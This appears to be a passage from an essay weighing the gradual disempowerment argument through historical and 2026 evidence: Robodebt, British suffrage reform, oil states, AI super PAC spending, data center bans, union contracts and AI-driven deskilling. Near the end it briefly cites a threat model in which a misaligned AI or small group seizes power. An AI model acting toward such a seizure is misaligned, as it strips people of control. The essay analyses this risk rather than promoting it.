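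The total number of AI devices authorized by the FDA grew by about 30% in 2025, a rate that would double the total about every 2.6 years. The AI uses reported by federal agencies nearly doubled in one year, and the share of lawyers using AI nearly tripled. These figures count products, projects and users rather than decisions, and growth from a low base tends to look fast. Even so, they suggest that the skeptics' argument holds best where an outside body has to approve each product, and much less well where employees can open a chatbot on their own.

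Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to remedy a harm. The government tested the scheme in 2015 and automated it on a large scale in 2016 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. When the system had no better information, it spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work. The government then demanded money back unless she could show that the figures were wrong.

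Before automation, officials carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year. By late 2016 the system was starting that many each week. A single agency may therefore delegate more abruptly than steady doubling would imply, because one decision by its managers can change how it handles hundreds of thousands of people.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way wasn't lawful without new legislation. In early 2017 the press reported widely on false debts, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average couldn't prove that someone owed money. The department didn't appeal, but it continued the practice until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. The government announced refunds in May 2020, a royal commission reported in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475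 million in compensation.

Stopping the scheme took a little over three years from its large-scale launch, and reaching the latest settlement took nine. If delegation started at 2% and doubled every year, it would reach 16% after three years and 100% in under six, so a correction that took nine years would come far too late.

Skeptics can fairly count Robodebt as a failure that institutions eventually corrected. The system used simple arithmetic, so critics could explain its error in a sentence, and each victim received a letter demanding a specific sum, which they could challenge in court. Someone who suspects that AI has too much influence over judges' drafts or the president's economic advice has no specific demand to challenge and may have no legal claim.

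## Did institutions adapt to earlier technologies for reasons that still hold?

Skeptics argue that institutions have adapted to every major technology so far and will probably adapt to AI too. If so, premise 6 of the gradual disempowerment argument, that the loss becomes irreversible, is false. Governments in industrial societies limited working hours in factories, regulated railway rates and licensed broadcasters. Over the same period they gave nearly all adults the vote and built welfare states, and people in these countries are now much richer and freer than their ancestors were in 1800. Adapting to factories took far longer than the nine years Australia took to settle the harm done by Robodebt, but skeptics still count it as a success.

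Borrowing an image from a book on military technology, Jedlička says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička offers historical parallels as illustrations and doesn't claim that AI will follow any of them.

The record is also less uniform than the skeptics' argument suggests. Germany industrialized as successfully as Britain did, but it became a full democracy only in 1919 and lost that democracy in 1933. Even if institutions had always adapted, that would be reassuring only if the reasons they adapted still hold. Proponents of the disempowerment thesis think institutions adapted because ordinary people had leverage, since factory owners needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If they are right, the history supports their premise 2 and offers little reassurance about AI.

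### How long Britain took

Britain industrialized first, so both sides argue about it most. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine and James Watt patented his steam engine, but the main reforms came much later.

| Year | Reform | Years after 1769 |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | First factory inspectors; most textile mills may not employ children under nine | 64 |
| 1847 | Ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in textile mills | 78 |
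| 1867 | Many urban working men gain the vote | 98 |
| 1870–71 | State commits itself to schooling for all; unions gain legal status | 101–102 |
| 1908–11 | Old-age pensions, then health and unemployment insurance | 139–142 |
| 1918 | All men and most women over 30 gain the vote | 149 |

Many people didn't live long enough to benefit when institutions adapted. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) reports that life expectancy in large provincial cities in the 1830s was only 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and 62,000 in 1848–49.

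Wages were slow to rise as well. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) calculates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work at ten in 1780 would have been about 70 before wages began to keep pace with output.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) argues that the pause was much milder. In newer data, output per worker grew by 38% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts also separates what wages could buy from what they cost employers. British cotton goods were getting cheaper much faster than what workers bought, so a wage that bought little more food could still be worth a lot more cloth. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages kept up with output after 1800. On these estimates, the labor share rose slightly,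 from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits gained at the expense of landlords. Allen estimates that the labor share fell to 44%.

If Crafts is right, adaptation hurt workers less than people often assume, which supports the skeptics. But that also makes the precedent less relevant to AI, because productivity grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770, or about 27% in total. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by more than that by 2030. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of rapid labor-saving progress badly hurting labor's share "must look elsewhere."

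Allen's explanation of the recovery is a further problem for the skeptics. New machines made capital scarce and profits high, and owners reinvested those profits. Once they had built enough factories, wages began to rise with productivity. This happened before unions had secure legal status and before most workers could vote, so institutions can't fully explain it. Wages rose because more capital meant more demand for workers, and Trammell and Patel expect robots to break that link.

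### When promises aren't enough

Workers gained a say in government through the vote, not through higher wages, and it isn't obvious why people who held power would share it with those who wanted to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites did so to prevent revolution, and they use a model to explain why smaller concessions would not have prevented it.

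Suppose most people are poor and earn 50 a year. If they controlled taxes, they could raise their income to 70. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth, but they would get 62 by dividing up the rest. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it is willing to pay the poor not to revolt.

The poor can organize a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and they know that the elite's payments will stop once the danger has passed. If they can revolt in one year out of four, an extra 20 in those years raises their average income from 50 to only 55, so they do better by revolting while they can. The elite therefore has to give them the vote, which lets them secure an income of 70 every year without relying on anyone's promise.

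If workers can revolt in three years out of four, the payments bring their average to 65, and they have no reason to revolt. So a workers' movement that is always strong may win money instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state but remained under a Prussian oligarchy until 1918.

The timing of reform in Britain fits the model fairly well. Riots spread across the countryside in 1830, two years before the first Reform Act, and crowds fought their way into Hyde Park in 1866, a year before the second. But one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the model is weaker than it looks. *Why did the West extend the franchise?* quotes the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the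 West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that the quotation joins statements from two occasions. Osborne argues that, in context, Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, such as votes for everyone, and not an uprising.

AI threatens this route to democracy because it could make revolts fail, while the model assumes they always succeed. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to put down a revolt, and some regimes fell because the soldiers refused. Rulers with machines that follow their orders wouldn't have this problem. In the example, suppose only three revolts in four succeed and the rebels get nothing if they fail. Revolting is then worth about 47 on average, less than the 50 that the poor already earn, so the elite doesn't need to offer them anything.

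A skeptic can reply that people in democracies already have the vote and don't need to win it again. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports this, but only because they assume that nobody can take the vote back. Yet they also describe how France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men by 1850, when the danger of revolt had receded. The skeptic therefore has to explain what would protect the vote once people could no longer threaten to strike or revolt.

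### Sewers, parties and war

Other explanations of British reform depend less on fear. On March 22, 1831, the House of Commons passed the first version of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines who voted for it and finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support were important, and that some members stood to gain politically, especially if their counties were to receive more seats. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence had none. Because the bill passed by one vote, almost anything that changed a few members' minds could have been decisive.

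Lizzeri and Persico show how an elite could want a wider electorate even if it had nothing to fear. Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters. A politician can buy a majority by giving 51 of them favors worth nearly £20 each. A sewer would be worth £10 to every voter, but those 51 would prefer the favors. If the town has 1,000 voters, the favors shrink to about £2 each, and the politician does better by promising the sewer. Members of the elite who were missing out on the favors therefore had a good reason to let more people vote.

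Public spending in Britain changed much as this theory predicts. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. That fall fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites were buying off a revolution, but they can point to later reforms such as legal strikes, free schooling and, from 1906, a modern welfare state.

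Rich people supported building sewers because cholera spread from poor districts to theirs. In an economy run by AI, they would still have reason to control epidemics but less reason to pay for schools. Lizzeri and Persico suggest industrialists may have wanted schools because they needed educated workers.

Party politics could also survive people's loss of economic leverage, since politicians who need votes have reason to court voters with or without jobs. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses 300 parliamentary votes from 1830 to 1918 to estimate what share of men each member of the Commons wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s onward, Liberals favored a share more than 50 percentage points higher than otherwise similar Conservatives did. The researchers think Liberals expected new voters to support them.

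Their other findings are less encouraging. Members from very unequal constituencies wanted to enfranchise 10 to 20 percentage points fewer men than members from very equal ones, presumably because poor voters there would have demanded higher taxes. AI could make countries much more unequal, which would make elites more reluctant to share power. Basu and colleagues also find that the First World War persuaded many Conservatives to accept votes for all men. The war had made it harder to exclude them, and a war fought by drones wouldn't have that effect.

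Moral argument depends least on the leverage of the people it helps. The children protected by the 1833 Factory Act had no votes and no union. Evangelical campaigners took up their cause, and landowners in Parliament could support it at little cost because other people owned the mills. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, but add that women's suffrage had no major consequences for redistribution between rich and poor. Moral appeals seem to work best when the powerful have little to lose. This gives some reason to hope that a rich elite would keep everyone fed, which it could easily afford, but much less reason to expect that elite to let everyone else overrule it.

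### States that live on oil

Oil-rich states offer a rough test, because their governments can manage with much less tax from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that such governments can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

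Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Denmark shows little about how oil affects a country's government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries didn't become less democratic as they came to depend more on resources.

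Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hides a turning point. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

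If they are right, oil revenue did political damage only after it reached the state. That should worry skeptics who want governments to tax AI heavily and share out the proceeds. The policy would protect people's incomes, but it would also give the government revenue that doesn't depend on their work. However, the finding is mainly about dictatorships that survive, not democracies that collapse.

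Norway is the skeptics' best example, and it does show that strong institutions can handle a windfall. It takes 78% of oil companies' profits, puts its oil revenue into a national fund and limits what politicians may spend to roughly the fund's expected return. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway had parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for women by 1913, long before it struck oil in 1969. The state also still depends on its people, because the fund pays for only about a quarter of the budget and most of the rest comes from taxing what Norwegians earn and buy. Norway therefore hasn't shown that strong institutions can do without taxpayers.

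The Gulf monarchies come closer to the world proponents have in mind. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, can't vote and usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. Citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but have very little say over who governs them. The rulers still worry about unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which an elite pays citizens instead of sharing power when it can get away with it.

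### Pensioners

Retired people in democracies have a lot of influence even though they can't go on strike. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for Americans who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing such cuts. Since 2011 Britain has normally raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Pensioners have this influence partly because they vote. In the 2020 US election, turnout was 76% among people aged 65 to 74 and 51% among those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

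Pensioners are good evidence that a group can do well without economic leverage of its own, but weaker evidence that everyone could. Workers have parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. A government that abolished elections to cut pensions would have to contend with workers as well as pensioners. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose these allies.

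Kuwait is perhaps the closest thing to a test. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state, which is funded mainly by oil. They have elected a parliament since 1963, and it has often questioned ministers and pressed for more generous benefits. But emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. It returned after the first two suspensions, so this kind of parliament has some value, but the emir could close it without risking the state's main source of income.

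### Myerson's local foundations

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, gives a different reason for doubting that the nineteenth century is a good guide. He points out that motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful by bringing them information from far away. Large organizations then needed many educated people to process that information. Myerson thinks the growth of this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century.

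AI could reverse this. Myerson notes that during the pandemic, some people could work from home because they mostly received and sent information, while others had to look after things in person. In principle, AI can learn to do any job of the first kind, including many of the jobs involved in running companies and government departments. Fewer people could then direct larger organizations. Myerson calls all such predictions informed speculation. The theory also fits the survival of democracy better than democracy's origins in Britain, where most men had the vote by 1884, before the great expansion of office work.

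In *How to Defend Democracy in America*, an essay that doesn't discuss AI, Myerson (2026) argues for protecting democracy by strengthening it at the state and local level. He reasons that people defend democracy when they can see that competition for their votes gets them better government. Voters whose party loses nationally can still see this if their town or state has real powers and they can vote out those who run it. Democracy is at risk when parties stop competing for whole regions. Twelve US states have no Democrats in Congress and eight have no Republicans, and voters there may see little to lose if a president from their own party ignores the constitution.

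Local government could also give people leverage that doesn't depend on their work. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) argues that AI could free elites from needing people's labor and taxes, but that data centers still need land, water, electricity and local permission. In *AI Needs a Grange*, Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026) look to the Grange, an American farmers' association founded in 1867, as a model for giving communities more control over AI. The Grange campaigned against high railroad charges. Several Midwestern states capped the rates in the 1870s, and Congress began to regulate railroads in 1887.

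Those farmers had leverage because they were a large share of the voters, the railroads depended on carrying their grain, and a company couldn't move its tracks to a friendlier state. A data center is just as hard to move once built, but its owner doesn't need the town's residents as customers and can choose another town before construction starts.

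## Will voters and organized workers stop the transfer of decisions to AI?

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, since they rarely include anyone like the farmers who campaigned against the railroads. If he is right, premise 4 of the argument (that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another) is incomplete, because each loss also gives people a reason to strike, organize or vote against whoever they blame.

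### How resistance could redirect AI

Jedlička starts from the idea that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. Depositors who think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may demand limits on it even if the real cause was bad management. Such beliefs matter politically once unions, parties and campaigners act on them. Jedlička thinks that because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, they may be better able to organize than the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

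AI also creates supporters, because people who work for AI companies or supply them want the industry to grow. Jedlička imagines them forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc opposed by an anti-AI resistance. Personal attachments could deepen the division. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. Some people who grow up with AI companions may defend them, while others may feel that AI restricts their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

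The results would probably differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the EU, with its strong protections for workers, may absorb job losses with less conflict, while the Chinese Communist Party can tightly control AI and what people say about it. Early decisions may also be hard to reverse. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart to lay the rails, and Britain still uses the width it chose. Lasting decisions like this help whichever side wins early, which could be the AI companies.

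Jedlička claims that people may react before advanced AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity," a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. If enough people believed that superhuman AI was coming, they might redirect its development or stop it, and the prediction would turn out false because people believed it.

Such a break would be hard to foresee. Jedlička refers to threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter made famous in 1978. Suppose that, in a crowd of 100 people, the first will protest alone, the second will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the protest never grows beyond one person, even though opinion in the crowd is almost identical. Polls are therefore a poor guide to how close a society is to revolt.

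He doesn't claim that resistance would win. A government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and disempowerment could continue for a long time before any unrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that grow rich from AI to spend money influencing policy and opinion, and Jedlička's AI-loyalist bloc would do much the same. So the disagreement is mostly about which side would be stronger.

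### More worry and more use

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Only 9% are more excited than concerned. Concern has kept rising among young adults, but overall it has barely changed since 2023, even though AI has become far more capable. People outside the U.S. worry about AI too. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a 37-country survey, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth.

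Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar system in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. They also found that 64% of adults agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. At least 29% of adults must therefore be in both groups. Among users, 39% say they are becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

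Young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). Yet in 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults.

This needn't be hypocrisy. A student may wish that nobody used chatbots for essays but still lose out if she is the only one in her class who doesn't. Proponents can cite this as an everyday example of premise 3, competitive pressure. Skeptics can answer that people in this position have good reason to vote for rules that bind everyone.

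### What AI money bought in the midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies could use their wealth to prevent such rules. Super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million of AI-related money on races for 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

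Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, the most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

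These defeats give skeptics only limited support. Most of the money White counted came from crypto companies. Democrats also did well nationally, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost anyway. The AI networks mostly avoided close contests, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis.

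Money spent on safe seats can still buy influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that crypto super PACs spread money across races their preferred candidates would have won anyway, which rewards loyalty to the industry and inflates the PACs' success rates. Much of their leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, though White thinks this year's losses have greatly weakened it. Both sides of the Bores fight received AI money. People who favor regulation may welcome Anthropic's help, but their campaign would then depend partly on an AI company's money.

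### The fight over data centers

Opposition to data centers has been much more successful. On election day, voters sided against data centers in all but one of 41 local measures across 10 states (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

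Candidates took up the issue of data centers in the 2026 midterms. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers. That is nearly five times what the AI super PACs spent in total. Of the 34 winners in governors' races called by then, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Some politicians had changed sides. Levy (2026) reported in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* that Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, and Texas's Greg Abbott, a Republican, had both courted data centers but moved to restrict them in the summer.

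Party loyalty limits the pressure, however. Most Republican voters opposed a data center near them, yet they overwhelmingly voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). More than half of all voters called the issue a major factor in their vote, but it wasn't the most important one.

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's House came within one vote of a statewide ban. In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), though that is still about twice the quarterly average for 2025. By September, New York had a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" centers, and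 other governments were passing restrictions before anyone proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

It is too early to know how many of these victories will last. Some of the November measures were only advisory, and a delayed project may still go ahead. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are fighting back and have begun to win. Above all, a town that bans data centers can still use AI that runs somewhere else, so its schools, employers and police may hand over just as many decisions as before.

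The bans could still help workers by making human work more valuable, though few of these voters have that in mind. Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on something that limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute. The bans would make compute scarcer if enough places refused data centers and developers couldn't build them abroad.

### What unions have won

In 2023 Hollywood's writers asked the studios to agree that AI wouldn't write or rewrite scripts or be trained on writers' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology instead. After striking for 148 days, the writers didn't win a ban on training, but they won a contract under which AI can't count as a writer, studios can't make writers use it, and studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers.

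Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts demanded a ban on automation, including equipment that still needs some human control. They struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the next February bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Ports may still introduce semi-automated cranes as long as the ports protect jobs. New York City nurses who struck in early 2026 won safeguards on the use of AI, although staffing was a bigger issue in their strike.

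Video game performers won what may be the most useful protection. Under the contract that ended their strike in 2025, companies need performers' consent to create digital replicas of them, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. This protects their leverage as well as their pay, because a studio could otherwise keep producing new dialogue in the voices of striking performers.

These cases show that unions can limit AI while employers still need their members. But the contracts bind only the employers who signed them, and eventually expire. The dockworkers will have to win their terms again in 2030, with whatever leverage they have by then. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few software developers, whose work AI has changed most, are members. In July, Narayanan urged AI researchers to set clear boundaries on what AI does in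 their own work. He thinks the political backlash will grow if they accept that AI will take over.

### Who objects to delegation itself?

Most of this resistance isn't aimed at the transfer of decisions to AI, and governments or companies could meet many of its demands without slowing that transfer.

| What people object to | What might satisfy them | Could AI still take over decisions? |
|---|---|---|
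| Data centers' use of water, land and power | Building elsewhere, or making developers pay | Yes |
| Job losses | Job guarantees or compensation | Yes, though job guarantees may slow it |
| Harm to children | Age limits and safer chatbots | Yes |
| AI making decisions alone | A person who makes the final decision | Yes, if that person only signs |

The best evidence on delegation comes from a Pew survey on AI in health care. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that only 5% of Americans are open to AI deciding insurance claims without human review, and 46% don't want AI involved at all. For translation, where mistakes usually matter less, 26% would let AI work alone and another 52% would accept it with a final human check.

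People object to handing decisions to AI when the stakes are high. But many would accept AI decisions if a human reviewed them, and reviewers often approve whatever a machine recommends. An insurer could employ someone to confirm 200 denials an hour and truthfully tell the public that a person checks every claim.

State efforts to limit the delegation of decisions to AI have had mixed results. Since 2025, California has let health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, makes the decision. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy on its own. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a union-backed bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. He had already vetoed two bills that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks.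 Campaigners seem to have more success protecting patients than restricting how companies run their businesses.

The AI industry's allies in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a national law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can discourage new ones, and Oklahoma's legislators held back on AI regulation in 2026. Under the order, the national law should spare state rules on child safety and most rules on data centers, two of the subjects that anger voters most, but the order makes no exception for rules about whether people or AI make decisions.

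### What nuclear power cost to restrain

Democracies have given up a powerful technology before. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, which never operated. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Germany shut eight soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Protest only partly explains why nuclear construction stalled in the United States, where utilities had begun canceling reactors because of rising costs and weak demand before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

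The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's nuclear closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and their pollution killed people. Decisions to give up nuclear power haven't held everywhere. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase it out but still have six working reactors, and Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025.

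Four conditions made it possible to restrain nuclear power. Accidents made the danger visible. Each power station had an address, an owner and a license, so opponents knew where to protest and whom to sue. Those opponents still had votes and could disrupt construction. And Germany didn't have to worry much about France keeping its reactors, since it could buy French electricity.

Data centers meet the first three conditions fairly well, which helps explain why the campaign against them has gone so far. Delegating decisions to AI often fails the first two. If AI drafts the options a minister chooses from, no one can see a harm or point to a building, and even the minister may not know what she would have decided otherwise. Voters and workers still have leverage in 2026, but they may have lost it if the backlash comes late.

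Foreign competition is a greater problem for AI than it was for nuclear power. Giving up nuclear power cost Germany roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of its GDP a year. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year, a country that refused to use it would have an economy about 25% smaller after 10 years, and about 44% smaller after 20, than if it had used it. Voters might reasonably decide that control is worth that much, but they would be under constant pressure to reconsider, and a country with hostile neighbors might not feel free to refuse.

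Barring AI from making particular decisions would cost much less than refusing AI altogether. An insurer can use AI to sort its paperwork and still pay doctors to judge the difficult claims, without giving foreign rivals much of an advantage. A rule requiring human judgment is easiest to win while enough doctors still judge claims for a living and know when the software is wrong.

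## Does gradual change leave time to correct mistakes?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because it would give more warning than an attempt to seize power by a misaligned AI or a small group of plotters. People might notice such an attempt too late to stop it, so he wants them to prepare for that now. They could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolded and would understand it far better than anyone can today. If everyone were about to lose all influence, everyone would have a very strong motive to prevent it. They could also use AI to help, since this scenario usually involves only mildly misaligned AI. However, people have good reason to hurry if they can win rules on AI most easily while they still have skills and leverage.

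Waiting can lead to better rules. Rules written in 2021 would probably have missed chatbots, and rules written today may miss whatever matters most in 2030. But extra time helps only while people still have the power to change course. They can correct a mistake if they notice the harm and act while an institution would still lose more by refusing to reverse it than by reversing it.

Suppose it would cost a government $10 billion today to take a set of decisions back from AI, and citizens could cost it $100 billion by striking and withholding taxes. If the cost of reversal grows by 20% a year and the citizens' threat shrinks by 10% a year, the two are equal when

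10 × 1.2ᵗ = 100 × 0.9ᵗ

which happens after about eight years. If everything changed twice as fast, citizens would have four years. If the government kept the cost of reversal at $10 billion, they would have about 22. (An institution may also change course because it wants to, and then nobody has to force it.)

Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that people would act in time, because they expect the loss of human influence to become harder to notice and reverse, and people to become less able to demand a correction.

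### Skills that disappear

A ratchet is a process in which each step is easy to take and hard to reverse. An insurer that replaces its claims assessors with AI can hire them back a month later, but after ten years many will have retired, the rest will be out of practice, and nobody will run the training course or sell the old software. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to start even before AI can do a job, because employers and students who think AI will soon take over have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.

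The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing procedures done without AI in the three months before the software came into routine use and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without AI.

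This is only an early warning. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centers did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI. The fall may therefore reflect a heavier workload. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

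Patients may still be better off while the software is running. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomized trials consistently find that doctors detect more adenomas with it. But if the Polish result is right, a hospital that later switched the software off would do worse than if it had never installed it.

Other experiments tested whether AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different tools for practicing math. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. In a 2026 experiment for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67% for the others.

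The Turkish study gives skeptics some support, because a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Hospitals could likewise have doctors do every tenth colonoscopy without AI, much as airlines send pilots back to the simulator. But practice costs money, and a company under competitive pressure has little reason to pay for skills it hopes never to need. Practice also has to start before the skills are gone.

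### Getting used to less

The Polish loss was noticed quickly because doctors already count the adenomas they find. Norway has a national registry that tracks how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 millimeters, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses that measure to study how working with AI changes doctors' performance. Few other jobs keep similar records. Nobody recorded how well ministers' advisers reasoned in 2020, so it would be hard to show in 2035 that their reasoning had become worse.

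Without records, people tend to compare the present with what they remember. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The stocks were smaller by the time they reached the next generation, who then took that lower level as normal. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome."

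Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

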